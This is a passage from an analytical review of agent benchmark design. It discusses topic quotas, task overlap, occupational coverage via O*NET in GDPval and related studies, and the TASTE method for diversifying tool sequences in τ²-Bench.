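The third and fourth stages can change the mix of topics. For example, if language models know more about famous films than about university admission rules, the third stage would remove more film questions. Wong and colleagues don't report how many questions each stage removed, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

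The finished benchmark has 200 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. An even spread over its 18 topics would give each topic about 11 tasks, or between five and six in each language. The main text calls the tasks "methodically balanced" across topics, but an appendix describes the number of questions per topic as uneven and warns against precise comparisons. The tasks were evidently meant to be spread evenly, but the result is only roughly even.

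Even 11 tasks per topic were too few to compare success rates in 2025, when the best system completed 5.1% of the tasks. That is about ten in the whole benchmark, or fewer than one per topic on average. Wong and colleagues therefore compared topics using a measure that gives partial credit for each correct row and penalises missing and wrong ones. These results come from models that are now more than a year old, such as OpenAI's o3, and are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

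On the softer measure, transportation and academic topics were harder for all the models. This is weak independent support for Du and colleagues' observation, because two topics picked at random from the 18 would include transportation one time in nine.

The length of the tables might also explain the result. The agents were more likely to leave out correct rows than to add wrong ones, so a topic whose tasks need long tables could look difficult whatever its subject. Length matters even more when every cell must be right. If an agent gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get 39% of tables with 939 cells entirely right but only 14% of those with 2,001. Those are the average sizes of WideSearch's English and Chinese tables, and this difference is one of several reasons to be cautious when comparing scores between languages.

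### Can two tasks in one topic be the same?

A quota controls how many tasks carry a label, but two tasks with the same label can still require nearly the same work. Neither DeepResearch Bench nor WideSearch reports any check that the tasks within a topic differ. The DeepResearch Bench team screened submissions against criteria that apply to one task at a time, as do the criteria in WideSearch's five stages. Reviewers may still have noticed and removed repeats.

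Experts who work separately may write overlapping tasks. For example, two transportation specialists, each asked for a difficult question in their field, might both choose the future of electric car batteries. Both tasks would pass the screening and count towards the quota.

WideSearch's published examples include a less clear-cut pair. One task asks for the minimum grades that certain American and Australian universities require for a master's degree in civil engineering. Another asks for the top five universities in each of five subject areas, with their rankings, application deadlines and fees. Only the second task needs rankings, so the two aren't near-duplicates, but both require the agent to find the right admissions page for each university, and an agent that confuses similar pages could fail both. In one recorded attempt at the first task, Gemini 2.5 Pro took a grade requirement from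 the University of Houston's website and listed it as Harvard's.

Checking for matching tasks within topics would take little time. With 11 tasks in each of its 18 topics, WideSearch would have about 1,000 pairs to compare, and reading them at 30 seconds per pair would take a little over eight hours. Answering all 200 questions once would take about 466 hours at the average recorded time. The check would still miss matching tasks in different topics. These could be common in WideSearch, because its topics vary the subject much more than the procedure. Every task involves finding all the items that belong in a table, then looking up the same facts about each.

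### Proportional quotas or an even spread?

Proportional quotas are better for measuring how well an agent handles a typical request, while an even spread is better when every topic matters equally. Researchers can reweight the topic scores from either set to estimate the other measure, but the estimate will be less precise.

Suppose topic $k$ has $n_k$ tasks and gets weight $w_k$ in the overall score, with the weights adding up to 1. If the results vary by the same amount $\sigma^2$ within every topic, the variance of the overall score is

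$$\mathrm{Var}=\sigma^2\sum_k\frac{w_k^2}{n_k}$$

An invented set of 100 tasks on 22 topics illustrates the size of the effect. Two topics each attract 15% of user queries, five attract 8% each, and the other fifteen attract 2% each. Proportional quotas would give each topic in these groups 15, 8 and 2 tasks respectively, while an even spread would give every topic about 4.5. The table shows how many tasks would give the same precision if they were allocated in proportion to the weights.

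| What the overall score should measure | Proportional quotas | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the typical request | 100 | 55 |
| Performance with every topic counted equally | 59 | 100 |

Using either set for the other's purpose therefore wastes over 40% of its tasks. Under proportional quotas, 30 of the 100 tasks go to two topics that together would count for only an eleventh of an equally weighted score. An even spread puts most of its tasks on topics that few people ask about.

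Neither approach gives a useful score for a single rare topic. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 35 percentage points with two tasks and about 23 with 4.5. Someone who needs to know whether an agent is reliable on a subject such as immigration law would need a separate set of tasks on it.

Rare topics can also be important. Quotas proportional to query counts would give a question about where to eat in Kyoto the same weight as one about whether two medicines are safe together, although a wrong answer to the second could do far more harm.

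An even spread has a different weakness, because each subject's share depends on how the taxonomy divides topics. Computing gets one share of the tasks if it is a single topic, but two if it is split into hardware and software. Proportional quotas avoid this problem, since splitting a topic also splits its queries. WideSearch shows how uncertain these divisions can be. Its abstract mentions more than 15 domains and its main text 18 topics, while another team that reused its questions counted 14 domains.

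A sensible compromise would be to give every topic a minimum number of tasks and distribute the rest according to demand. It would also make sense to publish the overall score under both weightings, since the choice of weighting can change the ranking, as it did for AgencyBench.

### Whose demand does a query log represent?

Chance error in topic shares is tiny in the DeepResearch Bench log. For a topic with 1% of the 44,019 queries, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is about who the users were. Du and colleagues, who work at the University of Science and Technology of China and the Beijing company Metastone Technology, describe the log as an in-house collection from a chatbot with web search, but they don't name the chatbot or describe its users. More queries from the same service would not reduce this uncertainty.

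DeepResearch Bench used one distribution of topics for both languages. If most of the users were in China, the 50 English tasks would also follow the interests of Chinese users. An American law firm or a Brazilian hospital might need a very different mix of topics.

The product also affects what people ask. Users learn what a chatbot does well and may stop asking it for things it does badly, so a log can under-represent the tasks agents most need to improve on. Nearly half of the original queries passed the filter for deep research, but users had typed them into an ordinary search chatbot. They might have asked for something else from an agent that could work for half an hour and return a long report.

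Other benchmarks use logs from research products. *DEER* (2025) took its topics from 5,842 queries to its makers' own deep research system. It kept the ten most frequent topics and combined the rest into an eleventh, called "Others". This leaves some room for rare topics as a group, but every task under "Others" could be about the same one. *DRACO* (2026) started from requests to Perplexity's Deep Research, then rewrote them to protect users' privacy and make them harder. Its makers expect research needs to change, so they designed the process to keep producing new tasks, with human reviewers as the final check.

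These logs describe the customers of particular services at particular times. Comparing topic shares across services would show how much demand varies between them, but the benchmarks use different taxonomies, so someone would first have to label all the queries using a single list of topics.

### DeepWideSearch: overlap between benchmarks

A set with no internal repeats can still overlap with another benchmark, because writing research tasks and their answers takes so long that teams often start from existing ones. For *DeepWideSearch*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks that combined a large table with a difficult search for the table's subject, and they built all 220 from earlier benchmarks.

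An initial set of 160 WideSearch questions yielded 135 of the tasks. A language model identified the main subject of each question, and a web agent gathered facts about it from official websites. These facts became a puzzle whose only answer was that subject, and another model put the puzzle into the question in place of the name. A version of the concert task, for instance, might describe Taylor Swift through clues and then ask for the same list of concerts. Human annotators spent about 40 minutes checking and correcting each result.

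The other 85 tasks came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, whose questions require a long search for a single answer. The annotators added a table to the required answer. For example, one question leads to the Chinese badminton player Lin Dan, and the new task also requires his competition results from 2010 to 2020.

Reuse saved a lot of annotation time. Annotating the 135 tasks based on WideSearch took about 90 hours, at 40 minutes each. Answering that many WideSearch questions from scratch would take about 315 hours at the average recorded time, even with only one person working on each.

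But the new tasks keep WideSearch's answer tables, so the two benchmarks overlap heavily. Lan and colleagues tested three leading models, alone and as agents. The systems identified the hidden subject of these tasks 89% of the time, which left them with essentially the original WideSearch task. For the tasks based on the BrowseComp sets, they identified the subject only 33% of the time, so finding the subject was a much larger part of the difficulty.

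Good results on both benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Averaging the two scores would count many tables twice, and an error in a WideSearch answer could make a correct agent fail on both benchmarks. WideSearch's answer tables were also already public when Lan and colleagues reused them, so a model trained on those tables could have an advantage on 135 of the 220 new tasks without having seen any of the new questions.

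The overlap could also be useful, because running an agent on both versions of a question would show how much the added puzzle lowers its score when the table stays the same. This requires matching each new task to its original and comparing the scores within each pair, instead of treating the two benchmarks as independent.

Combining sources can also distort comparisons between topics. Lan and colleagues found that history and games were the most difficult topics in DeepWideSearch, but tasks based on BrowseComp were much harder than those based on WideSearch. On a measure of how well systems found the items that belong in the table, they averaged 14% on the BrowseComp tasks and 46% on the WideSearch tasks. A topic with a large share of BrowseComp tasks would look difficult even if its subject made no difference.

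The same problem can affect languages. *CompareDR* (2026) reuses 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English, and balances the languages within every domain. But 15 of the Chinese tasks come from DeepResearch Bench II, while 12 of the English ones come from ResearchRubrics, which supplies no Chinese tasks. *CompareDR* acknowledges that a gap between the languages could therefore come from the difference in sources.

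## GDPval and the map of agent benchmarks onto US occupations

A log of user queries leaves out work that people don't yet bring to a chatbot. Labour statistics include this work because they record what people do for a living whether or not they use AI. OpenAI used a government database of these statistics to choose the occupations for GDPval, a set of professional tasks done on a computer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford later used the same database to estimate how much of American work 43 agent benchmarks, including GDPval, cover.

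### How OpenAI chose 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP and together make up about three-quarters of the economy. Within each sector, it ranks occupations by total pay (number of workers times average salary) and takes the top five that are mostly digital.

GDPval identified mostly digital occupations using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. The language model GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by O\*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. Retail supplied only four occupations, so there are 44 in total. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

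Choosing occupations sector by sector spreads the tasks more widely than a single national ranking would. Concierges are in GDPval because their total earnings, only $1.8 billion a year, rank fifth in real estate. Project managers, who rank fifth in professional services, earn $109 billion, so the sixth-ranked occupation there could earn many times more than concierges and still be excluded. In the version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their budget didn't allow for more sectors or occupations.

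### Thirty tasks per occupation, five of them public

Professionals wrote the GDPval tasks for their own occupations, in which they had at least four years' experience and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants and had at least five qualified people for each occupation. The professionals based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a person. In an example on the *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to handling reservations.

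Every task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Reviewers checked that it followed the project's rules, represented the occupation and gave another professional enough information to finish it. These checks applied to one task at a time. Matching each task to the O\*NET list for its occupation was the main safeguard against a lack of variety, such as all 30 tasks for lawyers being contract reviews.

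The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation. On average, the public tasks resemble the full set. Experts rated their difficulty at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the full set, and the median public task takes a professional five hours, compared with four for the full set.

OpenAI's published win rates come from the 220 public tasks, so the other 1,100 don't make them more precise. Experts compared each model's product with the human one without being told which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human product 47.6% of the time. The conference poster puts the best model in the updated results at about 74%.

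Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs OpenAI's tasks with a different harness and ranks models by comparing their outputs with one another. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain.

Five tasks are too few for a useful score on a single occupation, as with the rare topics in research benchmarks. Even all 30 tasks would leave a standard error of 9 percentage points at a success rate of 50%. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that an occupation also contains many kinds of work. They count one public GDPval task, producing a tool to assess the risk of applicants for federal grants, as evidence about inspection and design but not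 about grant administration as a whole. They conclude that anyone making a claim about an occupation needs to explain which activities its tasks test.

### Mapping 43 benchmarks onto O\*NET

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., March 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, using a single set of categories. In each benchmark, an agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks correspond to real work.

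The study uses two taxonomies built from O\*NET. The domain taxonomy divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work or management, then into occupations and specific tasks. The skill taxonomy sorts work by what O\*NET calls work activities, such as getting information or working with computers, and has three levels, with 4, 9 and 41 categories.

GPT-5 read each sampled task and listed every category in the two taxonomies that applied to it. For a set of tasks $E$ and a taxonomy $T$, coverage is then

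$$c(E,T)=\frac{|\varphi(E)|}{|P(T)|}$$

where $\varphi(E)$ is the set of distinct categories that at least one task reaches, and $P(T)$ is the set of all categories. Reaching a category a hundred times counts the same as reaching it once.

The table shows some of the results. WorkArena tests agents on business software, and SWE-bench consists of real software problems. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, and ColBench is a large synthetic set that Wang and colleagues classify as software engineering.

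| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks labelled | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (public set) | 220 | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| GAIA | 466 | 300 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| ColBench | 20,020 | 860 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 300 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 300 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 10,288 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

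WorkArena has 77 times as many tasks as GDPval's public set but covers about half as many domains and well under half as many skills, so a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its breadth. GDPval draws its tasks from occupations chosen to spread them out, while Wang and colleagues describe some of the large benchmarks as largely homogeneous.

Low coverage isn't always a fault. SWE-bench is meant to test software engineering, so it doesn't need to include nursing. Its low coverage matters when someone treats a SWE-bench score as evidence about work in general.

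### Counting families, not occupations

The formula doesn't specify which level of the taxonomy to count, but we can infer it from the domain percentages, which are all multiples of 1/23. GDPval's 47.8% is 11/23, WorkArena's 26.1% is 6/23, SWE-bench's 13.0% is 3/23, and the total of 56.5% is 13/23. Domain coverage is therefore the share of job families reached, and job families are the coarsest level of the taxonomy. A single task about preparing a budget would cover the whole family of business and financial occupations.

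Most of the skill figures are multiples of 1/41, which matches the 41 skills at the finest level. GDPval reaches 24 of these skills, and the whole collection reaches 35. But three benchmarks have figures of 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, or 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, which appear to be based on the nine categories of the middle level. One of the three is TravelPlanner. Its 44.4% and the 43.9% for WebArena, a set of web tasks, probably have different denominators, so the small difference between them is not good evidence that TravelPlanner covers more skills.

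Measured coverage depends heavily on how specific the O\*NET categories are. OpenAI found that the same 220 public tasks cover 26 of 41 work activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 specific O\*NET tasks (14%). The 1,470 are presumably the tasks listed for GDPval's own occupations, because O\*NET as a whole has 18,796, of which 208 is about 1%.

*GDPval* therefore covers 63%, 14% or 1% of American work, depending on which level of categories is used. None of these figures is wrong, but a coverage percentage means little unless its publisher also states the level.

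### When one task covers a category

Coverage is easy to achieve because one task is enough to count a category as covered. The study's 50 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday activities for simulated robots, covered nine job families, three times as many as SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues warn that robot instructions are often as simple as picking up rubbish and poorly represent real physical jobs.

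One remedy is to require a minimum number of tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all 44 GDPval occupations, so readers can sort them into the official job families and count five public tasks for each occupation.

| Minimum number of public tasks | Job families covered by GDPval | Share of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 57% |
| 10 | 9 | 39% |
| 20 | 5 | 22% |

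The five families with at least 20 tasks are sales, management, business and finance, office support, and arts and media. Legal work has only the five tasks written by lawyers.

A benchmark may have many tasks for an occupation but reach few of its work activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of the activities relevant to each occupation its tasks reach, a stricter measure than counting an occupation as fully covered if it has one task. Its 145 tasks for regulatory affairs specialists reach only 4 of 13 activities, and its 114 tasks for economists reach 2 of 10.

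Coverage also depends on what the labeller counts as relevant. GPT-5 listed every category that applied to a task, so a long request with background details could receive more categories than a short one. Hua and colleagues recommend separating the activities an agent needs to produce the scored output from those that appear only in the background. Under that rule, a request to fix a hospital's billing software would count as troubleshooting, but wouldn't count as health care just because it mentioned patients.

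### How reliable are the labels?

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with human judgement on a random sample of 90 tasks and found 90.9% agreement for domains and 89.3% for skills. Their appendix describes a larger check, with 20 tasks from each benchmark, in which agreement was 92% and 93%.

Agreement of about 90% is good enough for comparing large shares of tasks, but coverage is more sensitive to errors, and scattered errors tend to raise it. If a tenth of 300 tasks are mislabeled, just one of those 30 could add a job family that the benchmark doesn't cover. Errors are less likely to remove a common family, since one with 50 tasks stays covered if the model mislabels five of them.

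The disagreements occurred mainly in ColBench and GAIA, which have two of the highest domain scores. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could be classified as media by its subject or as computing by the work involved. ColBench may cover ten job families partly because its programming tasks have varied subjects, much as the hotel and physiotherapy cancellations had different subjects but followed the same procedure.

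GPT-5's labels seem to have missed some of GDPval's job families, since they gave it 11 while its makers' labels put its occupations in 13. GPT-5 may have labeled tasks by their content, so that a factory supervisor's staffing spreadsheet, for example, would count as office work rather than production. Across all 43 benchmarks, GPT-5's labels cover 13 families, the same number that GDPval alone covers by its makers' labels.

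### Which tasks did the model read?

GPT-5 labelled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. To save money, Wang and colleagues took tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when coverage rose by less than 0.1. If this means 0.1 percentage points, they stopped when a batch added no new category. For most of the larger benchmarks, including WorkArena and SWE-bench, GPT-5 labelled 300 tasks.

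A stopping rule like this can miss rare categories. If 1% of a benchmark's tasks belong to a family that hasn't yet appeared, a random batch of five will miss it 95% of the time. A random sample of 300 will miss it 5% of the time, but it has a 22% chance of missing a family with 0.5% of the tasks, which would be about 84 tasks in WorkArena.

The team tested the rule by shuffling the labelled tasks 500 times and applying it again each time. On average, it stopped after about 100 tasks from WorkArena and 90 from SWE-bench, and the team concluded that the order of the tasks matters little. But the shuffles included only tasks that were already labelled, so they couldn't reveal a category that appears only among WorkArena's other 16,533 tasks.

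Sampling probably doesn't explain the gap between WorkArena and GDPval. WorkArena would need five more job families to match GDPval's 11, and all five would have to be rare enough to be missing from a sample of 300. The comparison is weaker for the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Tech Brew (2025) reported that it has 240 projects, but the study includes only nine. Its domain coverage of 21.7% is based on those nine and could be much too low for the whole set.

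### Too much programming?

Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a job family they estimate makes up 7.6% of US employment. Other job families get little attention even though much of their work is digital.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
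| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, more than the number of tasks labelled. The total probably counts a task once for each domain it falls under, since 77% of tasks fall under more than one. If so, legal work appears about 58 times in the whole collection.

The shares also depend on how the tasks were sampled. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, a simulated online shop, account for 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the labelled ones. This is arguably an improvement, because these three large synthetic or repetitive sets would otherwise have dominated the result. But it means the percentages describe a mixture of benchmarks rather than the full pool of tasks.

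Only large labelling errors would overturn the conclusion about programming. Even if the labels had missed two-thirds of the legal examples, the true legal share would be only about 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour programming because its tasks are easy to specify and its results easy to verify. They also acknowledge that better software can speed up work in other fields, which is a reason to value programming more than its employment share implies.

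The map's evidence on skills is less clear. It shows benchmarks focusing on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. These percentages are low mostly because all work is divided among 41 skills, for an average of 2.4% each. Working with computers is therefore about as common as the average skill, and getting information is more common. Benchmarks may still focus on both too much.

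The benchmarks' neglect of interaction with other people is a more convincing gap, because it affects an entire top-level category of skills. GDPval doesn't fill this gap, because it gives the agent all the instructions at once and excludes work that depends on communication between people. An agent could write excellent legal briefs in GDPval and still be poor at finding out what a client wants.

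### Employment, pay or risk

The coverage formula gives every job family the same weight. A more general version lets each category $k$ have a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$c_w=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[n_k\geq 1]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of tasks in the category, and the bracketed term is 1 if there is at least one task and 0 otherwise. Setting every weight to 1/23 gives the study's measure of domain coverage.

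Weighting occupations by employment is useful for estimating how many workers an agent might affect. Weighting by pay is better for estimating economic value, but it gives less weight to a low-paid job such as personal care than to a management job with the same number of workers. Wang and colleagues report both distributions alongside the benchmark shares and find that the benchmarks neglect both management and personal care.

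GDPval selects occupations by pay but includes the same number of tasks for each one. General and operations managers earn 16% of the total pay of the 44 occupations but have 2.3% of the tasks. The five occupations in the information sector, such as editors and journalists, earn about 1% of the pay but have 11% of the tasks. Reweighting the results by pay would correct this but make them less precise. By the variance formula for unequal topic weights, the 220 public tasks would then give the same precision as about 80 tasks allocated in proportion to pay.

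Like quotas based on query counts, neither weight reflects the harm a mistake could do. Experts who reviewed a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that lost in GDPval rated about 3% as catastrophic, a label that covers results such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Risk is harder to measure than pay, and the employment statistics don't include it. Another possible weight is workers' preferences about AI agents, which Stanford SALT Lab has collected from 1,500 workers, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

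For a general-purpose benchmark, publishing the number of tasks and the results in each category would be more useful than choosing one set of weights, because a labour economist and a hospital could then each apply their own.

### Should physical work count?

Wang and colleagues keep physical jobs such as manufacturing in their taxonomy because they want to describe the whole labour market, so some of the uncovered work is work that an agent confined to a computer can't do. Excluding five of the ten job families that no benchmark reached as too physical would raise total coverage from 57% to 72% without adding any tasks.

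*GDPval*'s share of occupations depends heavily on which occupations are counted. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, concentrated on 287 computer-using occupations, far fewer than the 743 with some computer use in the later taxonomy.

| Occupations in the denominator | Number | Approximate share included in GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| All US occupations in the mapping study | 1,016 | 4% |
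| Occupations with some computer use | 743 | 6% |
| Computer-using occupations in the earlier study | 287 | 15% |

Physical work belongs in the denominator when the claim is about the economy or employment in general. Leaving it out makes sense when comparing agents that only use computers, since including it could not help any of them.

Sorting whole occupations into physical and digital is still crude, because the 60% rule allows up to 40% of a digital occupation's weighted tasks to be physical. GDPval includes registered nurses, who together earn $323 billion a year, and tests agents on documents such as care plans. All of the nurses' pay counts towards the $3 trillion, including pay for hours at the bedside. GDPval also leaves out digital work that requires private personal data or proprietary software, so the work it represents is worth considerably less than $3 trillion.

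## τ²-Bench and TASTE: different stories that need the same steps

A topic or occupation label doesn't show whether two tasks need the same steps. The hotel and physiotherapy cancellations, for example, needed the same steps, but their labels wouldn't show it. Customer-service benchmarks are a good place to look for such overlap because each task usually comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it.

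### An airline, a shop and a phone company

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent on a mock company's help desk. The agent gets the company's policy, a customer database and about a dozen tools. Roughly half of the tools only look things up, and the rest change the database. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions about what to ask for. The benchmark has 50 tasks for an airline, 115 for an online shop and 114 for a phone company. In the phone company's tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

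In the airline and shop tasks, the main check compares the final database with the one the reference solution would produce, so an agent can take different steps and still pass. In the phone company tasks, short programs test conditions such as whether the customer's phone has service.

This kind of scoring ignores lookups, because they leave the database unchanged. If the right response is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing ends with the correct database.

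### Fifty stories, thirty sequences

People who write such tasks usually start by imagining a customer, such as someone whose plans have changed. They write the request and then work out which tools would solve it. A wedding and an illness make different stories, but both may end with the agent looking up a booking and cancelling it. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) argues that this approach covers only a narrow part of what agents do with tools, because the task writers never look at the possible tool sequences directly. The paper measures the sequences in a corrected version of τ²-Bench.

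| Domain | Tasks | Different tool sequences | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 30 | 2.8 calls |
| Retail | 114 | 75 | 4.8 calls |
| Telecom | 114 | 94 | 4.5 calls |

The telecom tasks repeat least, and they started as small faults rather than stories. Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of faults, such as airplane mode being on, and gave each fault a fix and a test of whether the fix worked. A program combined the faults into 2,285 tasks, taking at most one from each group, and the team kept a balanced sample of 114.

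The airline figure makes the tasks look more repetitive than they are. The 50 sequences contain 142 calls but only about 100 pairs of neighbouring calls. A non-empty sequence has one fewer pair than it has calls, so only 40 to 44 of the tasks can have any calls listed. The other six to ten apparently have empty lists, which together count as one sequence. This is probably because *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which corrected the benchmark, left the main list empty where several orders of steps were acceptable and put those orders in a separate field. Without the empty lists, the remaining 40 to 44 tasks share 29 sequences, which is still a lot of repetition.

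Two tasks with the same tool sequence can also test different things. In one airline task, a customer with a delayed flight doesn't want to change or cancel it, so the policy rules out compensation. In another, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that the policy doesn't let the agent cancel. The reference solution to both is to look up the customer, look up the reservation and stop. An agent that hands out compensation too readily would fail only the first. A task's tool sequence describes its procedure better than its wording does, but leaves out the policy rule that decides the case.

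### Choosing the steps before the story

Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, starts with a tool sequence and then has a language model invent a customer who needs it. A sampler builds each sequence one tool at a time, looking only at the two tools before. It keeps two tables of n-grams, which here are runs of three consecutive tools. One table counts runs from sequences that a language model judged plausible, and the other counts runs from sequences it judged implausible. For a preceding pair $c$ and a possible next tool $t$,

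$$S^{\pm}(t\mid c)=\frac{C^{\pm}(c,t)+\lambda_0}{\sum_{t'}C^{\pm}(c,t')+|\mathcal{T}|\lambda_0}$$

$$P(t\mid c)\propto\left(\frac{S^{+}(t\mid c)}{S^{-}(t\mid c)^{\lambda_{\text{neg}}}}\right)^{T}$$

$C^{+}$ and $C^{-}$ are the counts in the two tables, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all tools. The constant $\lambda_0$, set to 0.1, keeps unseen runs from getting a score of zero, and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$, set to 1, sets the weight given to the implausible table. A tool is likely to come next if it often followed the same two tools in plausible sequences and rarely did in implausible ones.

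Suppose the agent has just looked up a reservation and cancelled it, and this pair of steps appears ten times in each table. Sending a travel certificate comes next four times in the plausible table and once in the implausible one. Changing the cancelled flight comes next six times in the implausible table and never in the plausible one. With $T=1$, the ratio is 4.1/1.1, or 3.7, for the certificate and 0.1/6.1, or 0.016, for the flight change. The sampler is therefore about 230 times as likely to choose the certificate as the flight change.

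The sampler learns over 3,000 attempts, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. When the judge rejects a sequence, it marks the faulty steps, and only runs that end at those steps enter the implausible table. The exponent $T$ falls from 3 towards 1, so the sampler strongly favours the best-scoring tools at first and explores more later.

The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, accepted 86.7% of the trained sampler's airline sequences, compared with 6.7% of random ones. The published rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests samples of about 30 sequences, but the gap is far too large to be chance. However, it shows only that the sampler learned to produce sequences the judge accepts as plausible, which may differ from what real customers ask for.

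A simpler method would be to ask a language model for varied sequences. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 and got 56 different ones, while their sampler produced 68 when it had to match the same lengths. They didn't check in this comparison whether the sequences were plausible, which matters because picking tools at random also easily produces variety.

### How far apart are two sequences?

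TASTE next draws 2,000 different sequences and selects 50 of them for the airline, or 114 for each of the other companies. To do this, it needs a measure of how different two sequences are. Edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one list into another by inserting, deleting and replacing items. These two sequences differ only in the kind of flight search:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence |
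|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get customer details | Get customer details |
| 2 | Search direct flights | Search one-stop flights |
| 3 | Book reservation | Book reservation |

Plain edit distance counts every edit as 1, so the distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the second sequence cancelled a reservation at step 2 instead of searching. TASTE's weighted version counts a swap as 0.33 if the two tools are of the same type (both lookups or both changes) and their names begin with the same word, such as "search", so the distance is 0.33. Swapping the search for an unrelated lookup would add 0.66, and swapping it for a cancellation would add 1. Inserting or deleting any step also adds 1.

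The penalties are a matter of judgement. Changing a flight and adding a bag both use tools whose names begin with "update", so swapping one for the other carries a penalty of only 0.33, although the airline has different rules for each. An extra lookup carries the same penalty as an extra cancellation, but mistakes in changing the database affect an agent's success far more than mistakes in looking things up. In Cuadron and colleagues' analysis of Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%.

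The selection uses K-medoids, which works like the k-means method behind HumanAgencyBench. Lists of tools can't be averaged, so the centre of each group, called the medoid, is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. For the airline, this leaves 50 medoids, each representing 40 sequences on average. Gemini-3-Flash checks the medoids again, and the next closest member replaces any that it rejects.

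### Inventing a customer and making them difficult

For each selected sequence, Gemini-3-Flash writes a customer's instructions and the matching database records. Programs check that the records exist and that the reference solution runs. An agent then attempts the task with the correct tool calls as hints, given out of order and with some details hidden. If it succeeds, the task is at least solvable.

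Gemini-3-Pro then makes the task harder without changing the tool sequence. It can add misleading records, such as a full flight on the right route, and make the customer vague, mistaken or pushy. In the easy version of one airline task, the customer, Liam Cohen, gives both of his reservation numbers and asks for $50 in compensation for a delay. In the hard version, he withholds the numbers, insists on a credit card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150 because three people were delayed.

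Some of the stories are contrived to fit their sequences. In the easy version of a retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because she supposedly closed it by accident. Someone who wrote the story first would be unlikely to include that.

### Coverage rose, and so did length

The generated tasks form τᶜ-Bench, which has the same number of tasks per company as the corrected original. The table compares τᶜ-Bench's reference sequences with the original ones.

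| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted edit distance between tasks | 3.76 to 8.42 (+124%) | 4.89 to 7.07 (+45%) | 4.32 to 5.50 (+27%) |
| Share of unique n-grams | 0.37 to 0.78 (+111%) | 0.39 to 0.65 (+67%) | 0.38 to 0.71 (+87%) |
| Tool entropy, in bits | 2.60 to 3.50 (+35%) | 3.23 to 3.38 (+5%) | 3.86 to 4.34 (+12%) |
| Average length, in calls | 2.84 to 11.36 | 4.82 to 10.66 | 4.53 to 6.50 |

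The share of unique n-grams is the number of different runs of consecutive tools divided by the total number of runs, averaged over run lengths of two to six tools. Tool entropy measures how evenly the tasks use the available tools. Keren and colleagues' headline gains of 124%, 111% and 35% all come from the airline tasks, where the tool sequences also became four times as long.

Edit distance tends to rise with length, since two sequences of 11 calls can differ in more places than two sequences of three. Relative to average length, the distance between tasks fell for all three companies. The rise in the share of unique n-grams is better evidence of variety, because that share normally drops as sequences get longer and runs of calls begin to repeat.

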